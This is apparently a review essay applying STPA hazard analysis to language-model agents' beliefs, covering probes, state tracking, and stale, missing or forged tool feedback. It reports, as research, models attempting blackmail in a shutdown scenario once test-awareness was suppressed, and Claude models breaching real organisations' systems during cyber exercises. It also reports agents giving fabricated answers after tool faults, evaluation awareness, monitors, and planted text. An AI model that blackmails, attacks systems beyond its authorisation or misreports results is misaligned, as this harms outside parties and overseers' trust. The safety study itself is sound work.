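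Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, treat a language model agent as a controller. They study a coding agent at an imaginary AI company, which they reconstructed from developers' public documents. They ask how people could lose the ability to check, reverse or stop the agent's changes. The three controllers in their control structure are a safety and security team, a software engineer and the agent. The agent acts on the company's code by adding to it and running commands. Its unsafe control actions include writing code after the engineer has told it to stop and running commands that go beyond its task.

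The analysts had a language model generate about 250 loss scenarios using Thomas's four classes. They found these too detailed to characterise, so they had a second instance of the model group them into general types. The paper gives the number of types as about 30, but its table lists 35. According to the table's cross-references, 13 of the 35 can explain the agent's own unsafe actions. Five of these belong to Class 1, five to Class 2 and three to Class 4.

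The Class 2 types include feedback that arrives late, is out of date or was accurate in a different situation. One Class 1 type, in which the controller understands its task more broadly or narrowly than the person who set it intended, is close to a description of a belief. This misunderstanding could lead the agent to run commands nobody asked for.

However, the descriptions refer only to "the controller", which may be a person or the agent, and they don't specify what the agent wrongly believes. "Out-of-date feedback" could mean an old copy of a file, a permission that someone has withdrawn or a cancelled instruction. By Leveson and Thomas's standard, these scenarios are unfinished, like their draft scenario that stopped at a missing touchdown signal. The 250 original scenarios may have included this detail.

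Because of the grouping, the table also links misleading or fabricated feedback only to the engineer and the safety team, although an agent could just as easily read a forged message. Carlucci and colleagues warn that using language models can skew which scenarios they consider, and they call the results candidates rather than a complete list.

Elsewhere in the paper, they discuss the process model of a different language model, one that monitors the agent. They write that a monitor that sees only the agent's output has "a narrower process model" than one that also sees the prompt. This treats the text in the context window as the process model. They also note that summarising the coding agent's context window loses information. Their STPA could have used the same idea to describe what the agent knows at each step, but it does not.

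The recommendations reflect this omission. Carlucci and colleagues would limit the agent's permissions, verify its output independently and use it only for the kinds of task the company has validated it for. They require that human controllers have access to monitoring data that automated components have not filtered, but none of their constraints requires that the agent receive complete or current information.

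A second method in the same paper, for studying how ordinary variation builds up over time, does track some of what the agent reads. The agent writes code, the company adds it to the codebase, and the agent reads the codebase before its next task. After several months, the evidence it works from may include its own earlier mistakes. Carlucci and colleagues mainly worry that these mistakes will enter the tests meant to catch them.

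### Borrowing a list of human errors

Another way to look for flawed beliefs is to start with known causes of human error. In *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents*, Bellay, Balint and colleagues (2025) suggest an AI agent's equivalent for each of twelve such causes, which safety specialists call the "dirty dozen". Fatigue becomes having more context than the agent can process. Lack of knowledge becomes missing reference material or outdated information in the model. Complacency becomes relying on training when newer information is available.

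These equivalents draw on both the context window and the weights. Bellay and colleagues also give examples specific enough to enter in a process model. An agent asked which team a basketball player belongs to may name a former team even when it has newer information. A medical agent may invent a patient's symptoms to fill a gap and recommend a dangerous treatment. An agent may call a tool labelled "deliver pizza" that fires a cannon, because the label is its only information about the tool. In STPA, the cannon example is a false belief about what a command does, and more accurate information about the current state of the process would not correct it.

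Bellay and colleagues suggest safeguards beyond retraining. They propose giving data-heavy subtasks to specialised agents so that the main agent's context window does not fill up and obscure its safety instructions. They also propose having the agent consider, before it acts, what could happen if the action failed, and designing its tools so that software can check whether a request is reasonable.

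The comparison with people is loose in places. In the paper's table, "lack of assertiveness" means that an agent's output is not relevant enough for whoever uses it next, but in the text it means that the agent loses track of rules spread across its instructions. The paper also provides no control structure or unsafe control actions, so it doesn't show which false beliefs matter. Being wrong about a basketball player's team is harmless in conversation but could be costly if the agent were booking the player's travel.

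Carlucci and colleagues specify actions that could cause harm, and Bellay and colleagues suggest beliefs that could lead to those actions, so an analyst could use the two together. For example, the analyst could take "runs commands that exceed the task" and ask whether the coding agent might have misunderstood what a command does or lost an instruction that limited the task.

### What the analyses assume and what they tested

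The works place the model in different positions and imply different answers about where its beliefs are.

| Analysis | Place of the model | Closest thing to its process model | Scenarios tested on a running system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbs and colleagues | Flight controller behind a safety filter | A learned mapping from observations to actions | No, the flight test was hypothetical |
| Crombie and Byrne | Tool that people tune, in the structures shown | None shown | No test reported |
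| Schulker | One component of a retrieval system | Retrieved records, by implication | No test reported |
| Barrett and colleagues | Part of the controlled process | Knowledge in the weights, by definition only | No, the example is hypothetical |
| Bellay and colleagues | No control structure | Context window and weights | No |
| Charnetzki and Pomales | Combined with retrieval in one block | None in the hazard model | Tests proposed, no results |
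| Carlucci and colleagues | Controller of a codebase | Context window, stated only for a monitor | No |
| *Who Analyses the Analyser?* | One of five controllers | None | Rules tested, but not beliefs |

Only *Who Analyses the Analyser?* includes experiments on a working system. Its analysis of the hazard-analysis tool goes from losses and hazards to unsafe control actions and then to safety constraints. It omits loss scenarios, the step in which an analyst would ask what the language model believed.

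For example, the language model may cite a safety standard that doesn't exist. The paper treats this as bad output, and its remedy is software that checks each citation against a list of standards. That is sensible whatever the cause, but an analyst looking at beliefs would also ask whether the language model had the list when it wrote the citation.

In the experiment, the researchers wrote 20 requests designed to provoke errors such as invented citations, and graded each response from 0 to 2. They then gave the model 21 rules for writing a good analysis. The average score rose from 1.03 to 1.85, and the proportion of fully safe responses rose from 10% to 80%. Eight more rules, such as keeping logs and recording the model's version, made no measurable difference, probably because they don't apply to a single request.

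The results show that instructions can make the tool behave more safely, but not whether the earlier errors came from false beliefs. A model told to cite only real standards may simply cite fewer. To test a belief scenario, researchers would have to keep the instructions the same, change the information about the standards available to the model, and see whether its citations changed.

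## Do a model's internal activations hold a picture of the situation?

If the file-cleaning agent misread its folder listing, the error should be somewhere in its internal activations, but these are unlabeled numbers. Researchers either try to decode a fact from the activations or change them and see whether the output changes.

### Reading activations and changing them

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a fact from another model's activations. To build one for the file-cleaning agent, they could run the agent on thousands of invented servers, half of which hold a second copy of the records. They would save the vector of activations at one layer from each run. A linear probe learns a weight for each number in the vector, so that the weighted sum is high when a copy exists and low when it doesn't. If the probe also predicts correctly on runs it wasn't trained on, the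 vector contains information about whether a copy exists.

This does not show that the agent uses the information. If the listing mentions a second copy, some trace of it will probably reach the activations even if it doesn't affect the deletion. The probe may also have learned something that only correlates with the fact, such as the greater length of a listing with two copies.

An intervention can test whether the model uses the information. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, describe a common form called activation patching. Researchers run the model on a "clean" input and on a "corrupted" one that differs in the fact of interest. They then run the corrupted input again, but overwrite some of its activations with those from the clean run. Let LD be the log-probability of the clean run's preferred output minus that of the corrupted run's preferred output.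 The effect of the patch is

(LD<sub>patched</sub> − LD<sub>corrupted</sub>) / (LD<sub>clean</sub> − LD<sub>corrupted</sub>)

A score near 1 means the transplanted activations restored the clean behaviour, and a score near 0 means they made no difference. If LD were 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 2.5 after patching, the score would be 0.75.

### Board games and hidden states

The best-known early experiment used Othello, a board game in which players flip each other's discs. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), researchers trained a GPT-style network on sequences of moves, and it learned to produce legal moves. Its input did not include the board, but probes could recover the board position from its activations. When the researchers altered the encoded position, they could sometimes control which moves the network made.

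These probes were non-linear, and linear ones did worse. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) showed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that this was because the earlier probes had looked for black and white, while the network encoded each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty", relative to the player whose turn it was. Linear probes worked with these categories, and adding simple vectors to the activations was enough to control the network's play. An analyst who probes an agent for "another copy exists" could make the same mistake if the network sorts folders by something else, such as whether they look safe to delete.

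Researchers often call this kind of representation a world model. According to *MetaOthello* (2026), the working definition is an internal representation sufficient to reconstruct the hidden state of the process that produced the data. A world model in this sense is narrower than a process model in STPA, which can also include beliefs about what a command will do.

Othello moves determine the board exactly, but an agent is often uncertain about its situation. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (Shai et al., 2024) studies uncertainty using hidden Markov processes, which emit symbols according to a hidden state that changes at random. An ideal observer who saw only the symbols would use a Bayes filter to track the probability of each hidden state. With three hidden states, each set of probabilities is a point in a triangle, and for one process the observer's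 points form a fractal.

Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next symbol. They found a linear projection of its activations that closely matched the fractal. So a network with no stored estimate can still compute one from the text. But this network only had to learn a simple process, so the result doesn't establish that a general-purpose model computes sound odds about a folder.

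### Unspoken words in larger models

Nobody can list every fact worth probing for in a model trained on general text. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, avoid the problem by looking for representations that the model could put into words. They study Anthropic's Claude models with a method called the Jacobian lens. It measures how a small change in the activations at one layer shifts the final layer, at the same token and at later ones, and averages the effect over 1,000 texts. If *J* is the matrix of average effects, *W* converts the final layer into a score for each token, and "norm" rescales the vector, the lens reads an activation *h* as

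lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* norm(*J h*))

The result ranks the words and word pieces in the model's vocabulary by how strongly the activation tends to make the model output them, now or later.

In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to complete a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" ranked high in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the vector for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions like this, swaps produced the answer that matched the swapped-in word in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

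Another experiment shows that information can be readable but have no effect on a particular task. The model did four tasks with short passages that never named their own language, and the language's name was about equally readable in all four. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" made the model call a Spanish passage French and give Victor Hugo, not Gabriel García Márquez, as an author who wrote in that language. But the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected an inserted French sentence, so it must have relied on some other representation of the language for those two tasks.

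When the model continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke its lines in about the right place, although no number for the width appeared in the lens. The number appeared only when a question required it. A word's absence from the lens is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks the information.

Two experiments with agents are more relevant to hazard analysis. In a safety audit, Opus 4.5 searched for news about research at Anthropic, and the auditor returned invented results. The model ignored them in its reply. The reply alone would not have shown whether the model had overlooked or rejected the results, but "fake", "injection" and "fraud" ranked high in the lens while the model was reading the results.

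In the other scenario, Sonnet 4.5 was an email assistant that discovered an executive's affair and learned that he planned to shut it down. It attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, and in 71% of runs it wrote that the situation was a test. Gurnee and colleagues then removed the vectors for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation" from its activations. The model called the situation a test in only 3% of these runs, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. In STPA's terms, the researchers had changed the controller's belief about its surroundings, and an unsafe control action sometimes followed. The model still refused in most runs, often on ethical grounds, so recognising the test was only one reason for its restraint.

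### How many changes can a network follow?

A folder listing describes a server at one moment. If an agent then moves, renames and deletes files without listing the folder again, it has to work out the current state from the listing and all later commands. Researchers study this ability, called state tracking, with a puzzle in which the model reads a series of rearrangements of a few objects and gives their final order. With five or more objects, the puzzle is as hard as a large class of other tracking problems, because each can be converted into it.

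Li and colleagues trained models, mostly with 160 million parameters, on sequences of 100 rearrangements. The models combined neighbouring rearrangements into pairs, then fours, then eights. This method covers 2<sup>*l*</sup> rearrangements after *l* layers, so a sequence of 100 needs at least seven layers. Probes and patching gave no sign that the models updated the order one step at a time. Some models first worked out whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half of the possible orders. These models generally did worse on longer sequences, but both types were almost perfect up to about their training length and much less accurate beyond it.

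Combining changes in this way also explains the theoretical limit. A network has a fixed number of layers, which run one after another, but the number of changes can keep growing. For the five-object puzzle, the number of layers required grows with the logarithm of the sequence length, assuming a standard but unproven conjecture in complexity theory. Doubling the number of changes adds only one layer to the requirement, but a long enough sequence will need more layers than any given network has. The three-object version has no such limit in theory, so the kind of change matters as well as the number.

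Tracking becomes harder when the effect of one change depends on the result of another. For example, the same delete command removes different files depending on the working directory, so an agent has to track the directory to know what it has deleted. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) gives a construction for such linked problems in which the total number of layers is the sum of those used for each problem.

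Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, presented the puzzle as program traces that occasionally print the values of variables. Transformers failed, while some recurrent networks, which carry a state from one token to the next, did well. Li and colleagues' models were more successful, perhaps partly because their training supplied the correct order after every rearrangement. Some newer architectures also carry a state but update it too rigidly for this puzzle. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, found that one of these could solve it with a single layer once the input could change the update rule.

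A transformer can get past the limit by writing down intermediate results. Each token it writes joins the context window, where the next pass through the layers can use it. A model that writes out the order after every ten rearrangements never has to combine more than ten at once. Gurnee and colleagues found support for this on school mathematics problems, where suppressing the strongest word-like representations did much less harm when the model wrote out its working than when it answered directly. An agent can do better by listing the directory again, because a new listing corrects earlier mistakes that a written result may repeat.

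### A wrong map or a wrong position?

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues tested whether a model that predicts routes well has learned the map behind them. They trained networks on taxi rides through Manhattan, each described by its origin, its destination and the turns in between. The most accurate network, which had trained on random routes, chose legal turns 99% of the time. But the street map the researchers reconstructed from its routes contained streets with physically impossible orientations.

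They also ruled out the possibility that the network had a correct map and only made occasional mistakes in writing its routes. When they added errors to true routes at the same rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one. The network also did much worse when they forced it away from its destination three-quarters of the time. They concluded that it was "very far from recovering the true street map".

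Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, disagreed. They examined the activations of the network trained on random routes and concluded that it had a faithful map and used it. Their probes identified the taxi's current intersection with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. They then edited the activations to place the taxi at a different intersection, one move from its goal. For 94% of the intersections they could test, the network chose the right move from the new position in more than half of the trials.

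The errors occurred when the network misidentified its current position on that map. It represents more than 4,500 intersections in overlapping directions, so a weak signal for the correct intersection can be confused with a signal for another one. This confusion was most common on long rides that were still far from their goal, which were rare in training. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the correct intersection, the share of rides with no illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

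In a hazard analysis, a bad map and a wrong position would both count as flaws in the process model, but they need different repairs. More map data might help if the network's map is bad, but correcting a wrong position requires better information about where the network is. Vafa and colleagues' reconstruction used only the network's routes, so it could not distinguish between these flaws.

Their original conclusion may still hold for their other networks. When Beckmann and colleagues probed two of these, trained on shortest or nearly shortest routes, they could reliably identify only 12.7% and 17.1% of intersections. A network that predicts well can therefore have either a faithful map or a poor one, depending largely on its training data.

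A later paper, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), examines how a model extrapolates from a few examples of a new task. The researchers trained a network on the motion of orbiting bodies and tested whether its extrapolations tended to follow Newton's laws. If it had learned those laws, it should need little data to predict the forces between the bodies. Beckmann and colleagues cite the work as evidence that models can have trouble transferring what they learn between tasks with the same underlying structure.

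The 2025 study found that, in Othello, models tended to group positions by which next moves were legal. Beckmann and colleagues found that their network grouped intersections in a similar way and also had an accurate map. The grouping prevented some errors, because the network could confuse two intersections with the same exits and still give the taxi a legal turn.

### When does a representation count as a belief?

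In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four conditions for calling an internal representation belief-like. A representation can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

**Accuracy** means that the representation is mostly right about matters on which the model should have true beliefs. The street map and the Othello board both do well here. Accuracy is harder to establish for general statements, because other properties, such as being easy to verify online, can coincide with truth in the test data. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier re-examined probes that detected true statements with more than 80% accuracy. When they added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", the probes' accuracy on a set of common facts fell to between 40 and 60%.

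The second condition, coherence, requires the representation to be consistent, both logically and across rewordings. A model that represents "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true should also represent "the dog is to the left of the cup" as true. Shai and colleagues' network meets this condition most clearly, since its activations match a consistent set of probabilities. The failure on negated sentences counts against the probes for general truth. The Jacobian lens is hard to judge by this standard because it lists single words. If "backup" and "deleted" both rank high, the analyst can't tell from the list whether the model represents the backup as deleted.

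Uniformity requires the same method of reading the activations to work across subjects. Herrmann and Levinstein report weak evidence against uniformity. Marks and Tegmark found that the direction in the activations that separated true from false differed between positive and negative statements about cities. Gurnee and colleagues got mixed results when they swapped one concept for another across sixteen kinds of question, for instance replacing France with China in questions about capitals, languages and continents. The swap produced the answer that matched the new concept in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words.

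The last condition, use, is that the representation affects the output as a belief should. The newer evidence is strongest here, because the spider, taxi and blackmail experiments all changed behaviour by changing activations. However, use depends on the task. The readable representation of "Spanish" met the condition when the model answered questions about the language, but not when it continued the passage.

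Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether beliefs must also be stable over time. Stability matters for an agent because it recomputes its activations at every call. It could represent the records as having another copy during one call but not the next, even though nothing on the server had changed.

### Reading the activations of a deployed agent

An analyst with access to the activations, such as the model's developer or anyone running a model with published weights, could test for a belief chosen in advance. For the file-cleaning agent, this would be the belief that another copy of the records exists. The analyst could create test servers with and without a copy, vary the folder names and wording, and include negated statements like "no other copy exists". If a probe still worked across these cases, the analyst could patch the activations to see whether the agent's choice to delete changed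 accordingly. If the probe passed both tests, the analyst could use it to monitor the live agent just before each deletion.

If a reading of the model's activations indicated "another copy exists", the analyst would still have to check whether the server held another copy. If it did not, the reading would be direct evidence of a false belief, which neither the deletion nor the text of the log could provide.

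Current methods can't produce a complete list of what the agent believes. They are also least dependable in unfamiliar conditions, which is where the taxi network lost track of its location, so a probe that works on short tests may mislead after hours of real work. A new version of the model would need its own tests. Li and colleagues found that even changing the order of the training data could lead the same network to learn a different way of tracking state.

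## What happens when the information reaching the agent is missing, out of date or false?

A language model can interpret its context window correctly and still be wrong about the world, because the text may leave out a fact, describe a situation that has since changed, or contain a falsehood. A probe of the model's activations would be of limited use, because it would find a belief that follows sensibly from the text. The engineer would still have to find out why the text was inadequate.

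### Facts that nobody supplies

A language model has no clock and computes nothing between calls, so a one-second pause and a one-week pause look the same in the context window unless the scaffold records the time.

*Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) tested pairs of agents that negotiated the terms of a job within 240, 300 or 360 seconds. The experimenters assumed that the agents produced 150 words a minute. Some agents knew only the total time, while others also received the remaining time at every turn, which often improved the results substantially. When the limit was a number of turns instead, the agents reached a deal almost every time, probably because they could count the turns in the text.

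Agents also often lack information about their permissions, though they can discover some of them by trying an action and being refused. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) ran four agents through multi-step tasks on a real file system and made some of their tool calls fail. In 78.1% of runs where the operating system denied access to a file, the agents gave no result or reported that the data was unavailable. In 15.3%, they asserted a wrong or unsupported answer.

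A refusal is therefore fairly effective feedback, but it comes only if the software enforces the limits people intend. Suppose a company wants the file-cleaning agent to delete only temporary files, but the agent's account can delete anything. The agent deletes "backup_old", the command succeeds, and the agent gets no message that it has exceeded its authority.

### Real or staged?

An agent often can't tell whether it is working on a live system. Testers build simulated companies with realistic emails and servers, so the same text could come from a test or from real use. The model's assumptions about the stakes then come from its weights.

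This assumption can change what the model does. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed Sonnet 4.5's representations of words such as "fake" and "fictional", it began to attempt blackmail in a small share of runs. Their scenario resembles one in Anthropic's 2025 study of agentic misalignment, the company's term for models deliberately choosing harmful actions. In that study, Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail much more often when it wrote that the situation was real than when it wrote that it was a test.

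The 2025 result is a correlation. The model produced both the statement and the action in the same run, so something else in its reasoning could have influenced both. Gurnee and colleagues changed the representation directly, so their smaller effect is better evidence that the belief itself matters. Anthropic attributed the harmful behaviour in its study to deliberate reasoning rather than confusion, according to a passage reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026). But a model that took the staged emails to be real had a false belief, even if it reasoned deliberately from there.

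In the email scenario, suspecting a test made the model behave better. The same suspicion can make it behave worse when the task is to break into computers, because a simulated computer has no owner to harm. An analyst therefore can't classify "believes this is a test" as safe or unsafe without naming the control action.

### The July 2026 breaches

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The models were doing exercises in which they had to break into another machine on a network and find hidden information. Anthropic had told them in the prompt that the environment was a simulation with no internet access. But the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company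 that provided the environment.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which this led to a breach. In STPA's format, the unsafe control action is that the model attacks a computer when the computer belongs to an outside organisation. According to Anthropic, all three models involved initially assumed that the real systems they found were part of the exercise. Their responses differed as evidence to the contrary accumulated.

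Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its simulated target, but found a real company with a matching name and assumed it was the intended target. In all four of its runs, it eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. In two of the runs, it concluded that the real company must be part of the exercise.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, and the package ran on 15 real systems. Early in the run, the model wrote that doing this would be unacceptable on the real internet. It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because it did not recognise the genuine organisations vouching for the security of its connections. It also took the systems' 2026 date as proof that the environment was staged. When automated scanners installed the package, the model took them for scripted participants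 in the exercise.

The last model, an internal research version, also treated the machines it reached as simulated for most of its run. It then noticed that a machine it had compromised was in a cloud account unrelated to the exercise. It concluded that the target was real and stopped.

The false statement in the prompt can explain how each attack began, but not why one model stopped and another continued. Opus 4.7 had corrected its belief that the target was simulated, so any false belief that explains its later actions must be a different one, such as the belief that the exercise authorised attacks on real companies.

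In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, and said the models' belief that they were in a simulation was arguably reasonable. Anthropic based this on its own reading of the transcripts, and returned to the question in September. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the September assessment added a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accessed outside systems in January. An Italian commentary, noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, says the assessment contradicts the July explanation that the models attacked because they believed the targets were simulated.

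The July account is therefore weak evidence of what the models believed. The error in the prompt is better established, because Anthropic said again in September that it had told the models they had no internet access when they did. Anthropic has also agreed to an independent investigation by METR, which evaluates AI systems.

Missing information mostly fits the fourth of Leveson and Thomas's causes, in which the design never provides the information. For example, the scaffold may lack a clock, a statement of permissions or a marker for a live system. If the fact exists but the scaffold leaves it out, the third cause, in which the information never arrives, fits better.

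The July breaches are harder to classify. The prompt gave the models incorrect information about internet access, which is the first cause, and set no limits on where they could look, which is the fourth. Anthropic thinks a clear list of permitted targets would probably have kept the models off the internet, so the missing limits may have mattered as much as the false information. Leveson and Thomas treat a missing fact as a design flaw, but testers may also withhold information on purpose, because an agent that recognises a test may behave differently.

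### Information that has aged

A correct statement can become false when the world changes. The knowledge in a model's weights dates from its training, a note in memory dates from when the agent wrote it, and a tool output describes the moment when the tool ran. If the file-cleaning agent lists a folder at 9:00 and a colleague moves the only copy of the records there at 9:30, the listing in the agent's context window still omits them at 10:00.

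Notes are particularly easy to misread because the scaffold may load them long after the conversation that explained them. A note that the records are safe on another server may have been true when the agent wrote it but become false when someone later cleared that server. If the note has no date, the model can't tell whether it is a day or a year old. Saving a newer note may not help, since the scaffold might load only the old one.

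Cheng, Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, tested whether agents recheck tool results at the right times. They built 1,864 conversations from 76 scenarios, ranging from archives that hardly change to stock markets that change within seconds. Each conversation ended with a question that the agent could answer from an earlier tool result or by calling the tool again. In one kind of conversation, the agent had completed a booking and the user later asked whether it was still in place.

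The researchers made three versions of each conversation, with a short, medium or long gap before the last question. At least five people judged each version, and the researchers kept the 3,016 cases in which they clearly favoured one choice. A model's score was

½ × (share of "check again" cases in which it called a tool + share of "answer directly" cases in which it did not)

A model that always called a tool would score 50%, because it would get every case of the first kind right and every case of the second kind wrong. Random guessing would also score about 50%.

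Without timestamps, the best of 18 models scored just over 55%. Low scores were inevitable because the three versions of each conversation differed only in timing, so the models received identical text. But when Cheng and colleagues put a timestamp on every message, no model scored more than 65%. The timestamps led most models to call tools more often whether or not a check was needed, so the models became only slightly better at judging when to check. They also checked more often in longer conversations, which suggests that they used the number of turns as a rough measure of how old the information was.

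The Qwen3 models' reasoning traces support this interpretation, since fewer than 4% of them contained a timestamp. A general reminder in the prompt to consider elapsed time had little or no effect on the models' scores.

These models are from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better. The test also measures agreement with people's preferences, not whether the information had changed. A model that trusted a two-hour-old stock price would score badly even if the price hadn't changed. This scoring is reasonable for a safety test because the agent can't know in advance when the old value is still right.

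Mythos 5's mistake about the date may be a real example of outdated knowledge from training. Anthropic does not explain why the model took 2026 as evidence of staging, but a likely reason is that its training data ended earlier, so the date seemed to be in the future. If so, outdated knowledge led the model to reject a correct reading that could have helped show that the systems were real.

The closest of the handbook's causes is the third, in which information arrives late or never. The fit is poor because the original information was correct and arrived on time. It became wrong only later, and no update arrived. A brake computer's sensors send it new readings automatically, but a language model agent often gets new information only by calling a tool. The agent can therefore lack feedback because it failed to act, so an analyst should also consider "does not check the folder again before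 deleting it" as a possible unsafe control action.

When results carry timestamps, part of the problem falls under the second cause, because the agent has the information it needs to tell that a result is old but misinterprets or ignores it.

### Tools that fail without an error

A broken tool usually returns an error message, but it can also return a wrong result that looks normal. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) gives the example of an agent that asks an online catalogue how many samples meet two conditions. One of the filters has a slightly wrong name, so the catalogue ignores it and counts every sample that meets the other condition. The catalogue still reports success and returns a number in the expected format.

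The researchers tried plausible mistakes on 15 public research services, and 11 answered at least one of them in this way. Ten ignored a misnamed filter and returned the unfiltered count, which was up to 691 times too large. Of the 14 services on which they could test page sizes, six returned fewer records than requested and gave no error. Three dropped a filter when its value contained a typing mistake, such as an invalid year.

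*Tools Fail* (2024), an early study of the problem, looked at whether models notice incorrect tool outputs that come without an error message. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) measured this in longer tasks, giving six models 24 tasks in simulated services such as file systems, travel bookings and share trading, and introducing one fault into most runs. Three of the four types of fault (a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter) produced an explicit error. In the fourth, the call succeeded but the result was wrong. For example, a number was 20 to 60% too high or too low, or a list lacked an item.

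The models reported a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and 58.8% of trials with a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the call succeeded normally, so a report in a trial with a fault doesn't always show that the model noticed the fault. If these unrelated reports were equally common with and without a fault, the models noticed the wrong value in about 44% of trials, since (58.8 − 26.8) / (100 − 26.8) ≈ 0.44, and the explicit error in about 88%.

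For these figures, another language model classified what the models wrote. It agreed with a human coder on 85.9% of the trials that both labelled. A model that noticed a wrong value but didn't mention it would count as having missed it.

Across three pairs of related models, the versions that reasoned at length before acting noticed 9.3 percentage points fewer faults than the others, although the difference was clear in only one pair. Kraishan also tried instructing one pair to check every tool result, but this did not help. The models noticed 60.6% of wrong values without the instruction and 59.6% with it.

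Wrong values had little effect on the final state of Kraishan's environments. After such a fault, 60.4% of trials ended in the same state as a fault-free run, compared with 63.3% when he simply repeated the fault-free run. He explains that the models often only read the wrong value, so it changed what they told the user but not what they did. The result would be less reassuring for an agent that reads a folder listing to decide what to delete.

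Kaynar and colleagues looked more closely at the answers agents give after a fault, using 2,100 runs and nine types of fault. A separate language model compared each final answer with the known correct one. The agent answered correctly in 45.6% of runs, gave a wrong or unsupported answer in 17.3%, and gave no result or admitted that it could not get one in the remaining 37.1%. When a tool returned only part of the data, the share of wrong or unsupported answers rose to 38.3%.

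In one of these runs, an agent reported a total revenue of $32,000 when the correct figure was $48,750, because the tool had returned only half of the rows. The agent added up those rows correctly, and its only mistake was to assume that it had all of them. Kaynar and colleagues call such answers fabrications, but in a hazard analysis this one is a false belief caused by inadequate feedback, and it would need a different safeguard from an invented number.

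The agents seldom questioned partial or corrupted data. In 554 of the 609 runs in which such a fault took effect, they repeated the call at most once. Repeating it would not have helped, because the tool would have kept returning damaged data. The 38.3% figure may also understate the true effect of partial data, because in 84 of the 307 runs where that fault occurred, it changed nothing, for example because the result had only one row to begin with.

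The type of fault explained only about 6% of the variation in wrong answers, and the choice of model only about 4%. But DeepSeek-V4 gave wrong or unsupported answers in 5.5% of all faulted runs and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 19.0%, although the two reached the correct answer about equally often.

### When the agent has a warning

In their own test, Dip and colleagues made the fault harder to detect. Agents had to count the records in a 400-item catalogue that met two or three conditions, and the catalogue returned only a number. The fault recurred on every call, so asking again gave the same wrong count. Seven models with publicly available weights reported a wrong count in 74.0% of faulted runs on average, ranging from 32% to 87% by model. GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer and more capable model, reported a wrong count in 89.4% of faulted runs, although it was right in 98.6% of runs without a fault.

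These error rates are high partly because nothing in the response contradicted the count. In Kraishan's tasks, a model could sometimes spot a fault by comparing values, for example when the fuel level exceeded the tank's capacity. In the catalogue test, it would have had to send extra queries to check whether the numbers were consistent.

Dip and colleagues then supplied that evidence by having software run the extra queries and a second language model judge the results. The judge flagged 82.4% of faulted runs and 13.9% of fault-free runs as suspect. The agents still reported the suspect count in 77.4% of the flagged runs.

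The agents had noticed at least some of the warnings. In a similar test with automatic warnings, their stated confidence fell from 1.00 in fault-free runs to 0.43, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. When the prompt also allowed the answer "cannot be determined", wrong answers fell from 70.1% to 18.2%. Many of the earlier errors therefore seem to have come from a tendency to give a number rather than a firm belief that it was right.

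### Wrong documents and planted text

An agent also relies on documents, which may come from a search or from the developer. Dip and colleagues tested the effect of a small error by giving agents the documentation for nine real research services with one filter name changed. With the correct documentation, the seven models with public weights answered 92.1% of questions correctly. With the altered version, they answered 3.5% correctly and gave a wrong count in 89.8% of runs. The mistake was hard to discover because the services ignored the unknown filter and returned a normal-looking answer.

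The agent was wrong about what a command does, as in Bellay and colleagues' example of the mislabelled tool. It would have needed a correct description of the command, or an error message when it used a name the service did not recognise.

An attacker can exploit the same reliance on text by putting false statements in a web page, email or file that the agent will read. STPA treats such statements as spoofed feedback. Models sometimes recognise planted text, as Opus 4.5 appeared to do with the auditor's invented search results, but a convincing forgery may contain nothing to distinguish it from a genuine report.

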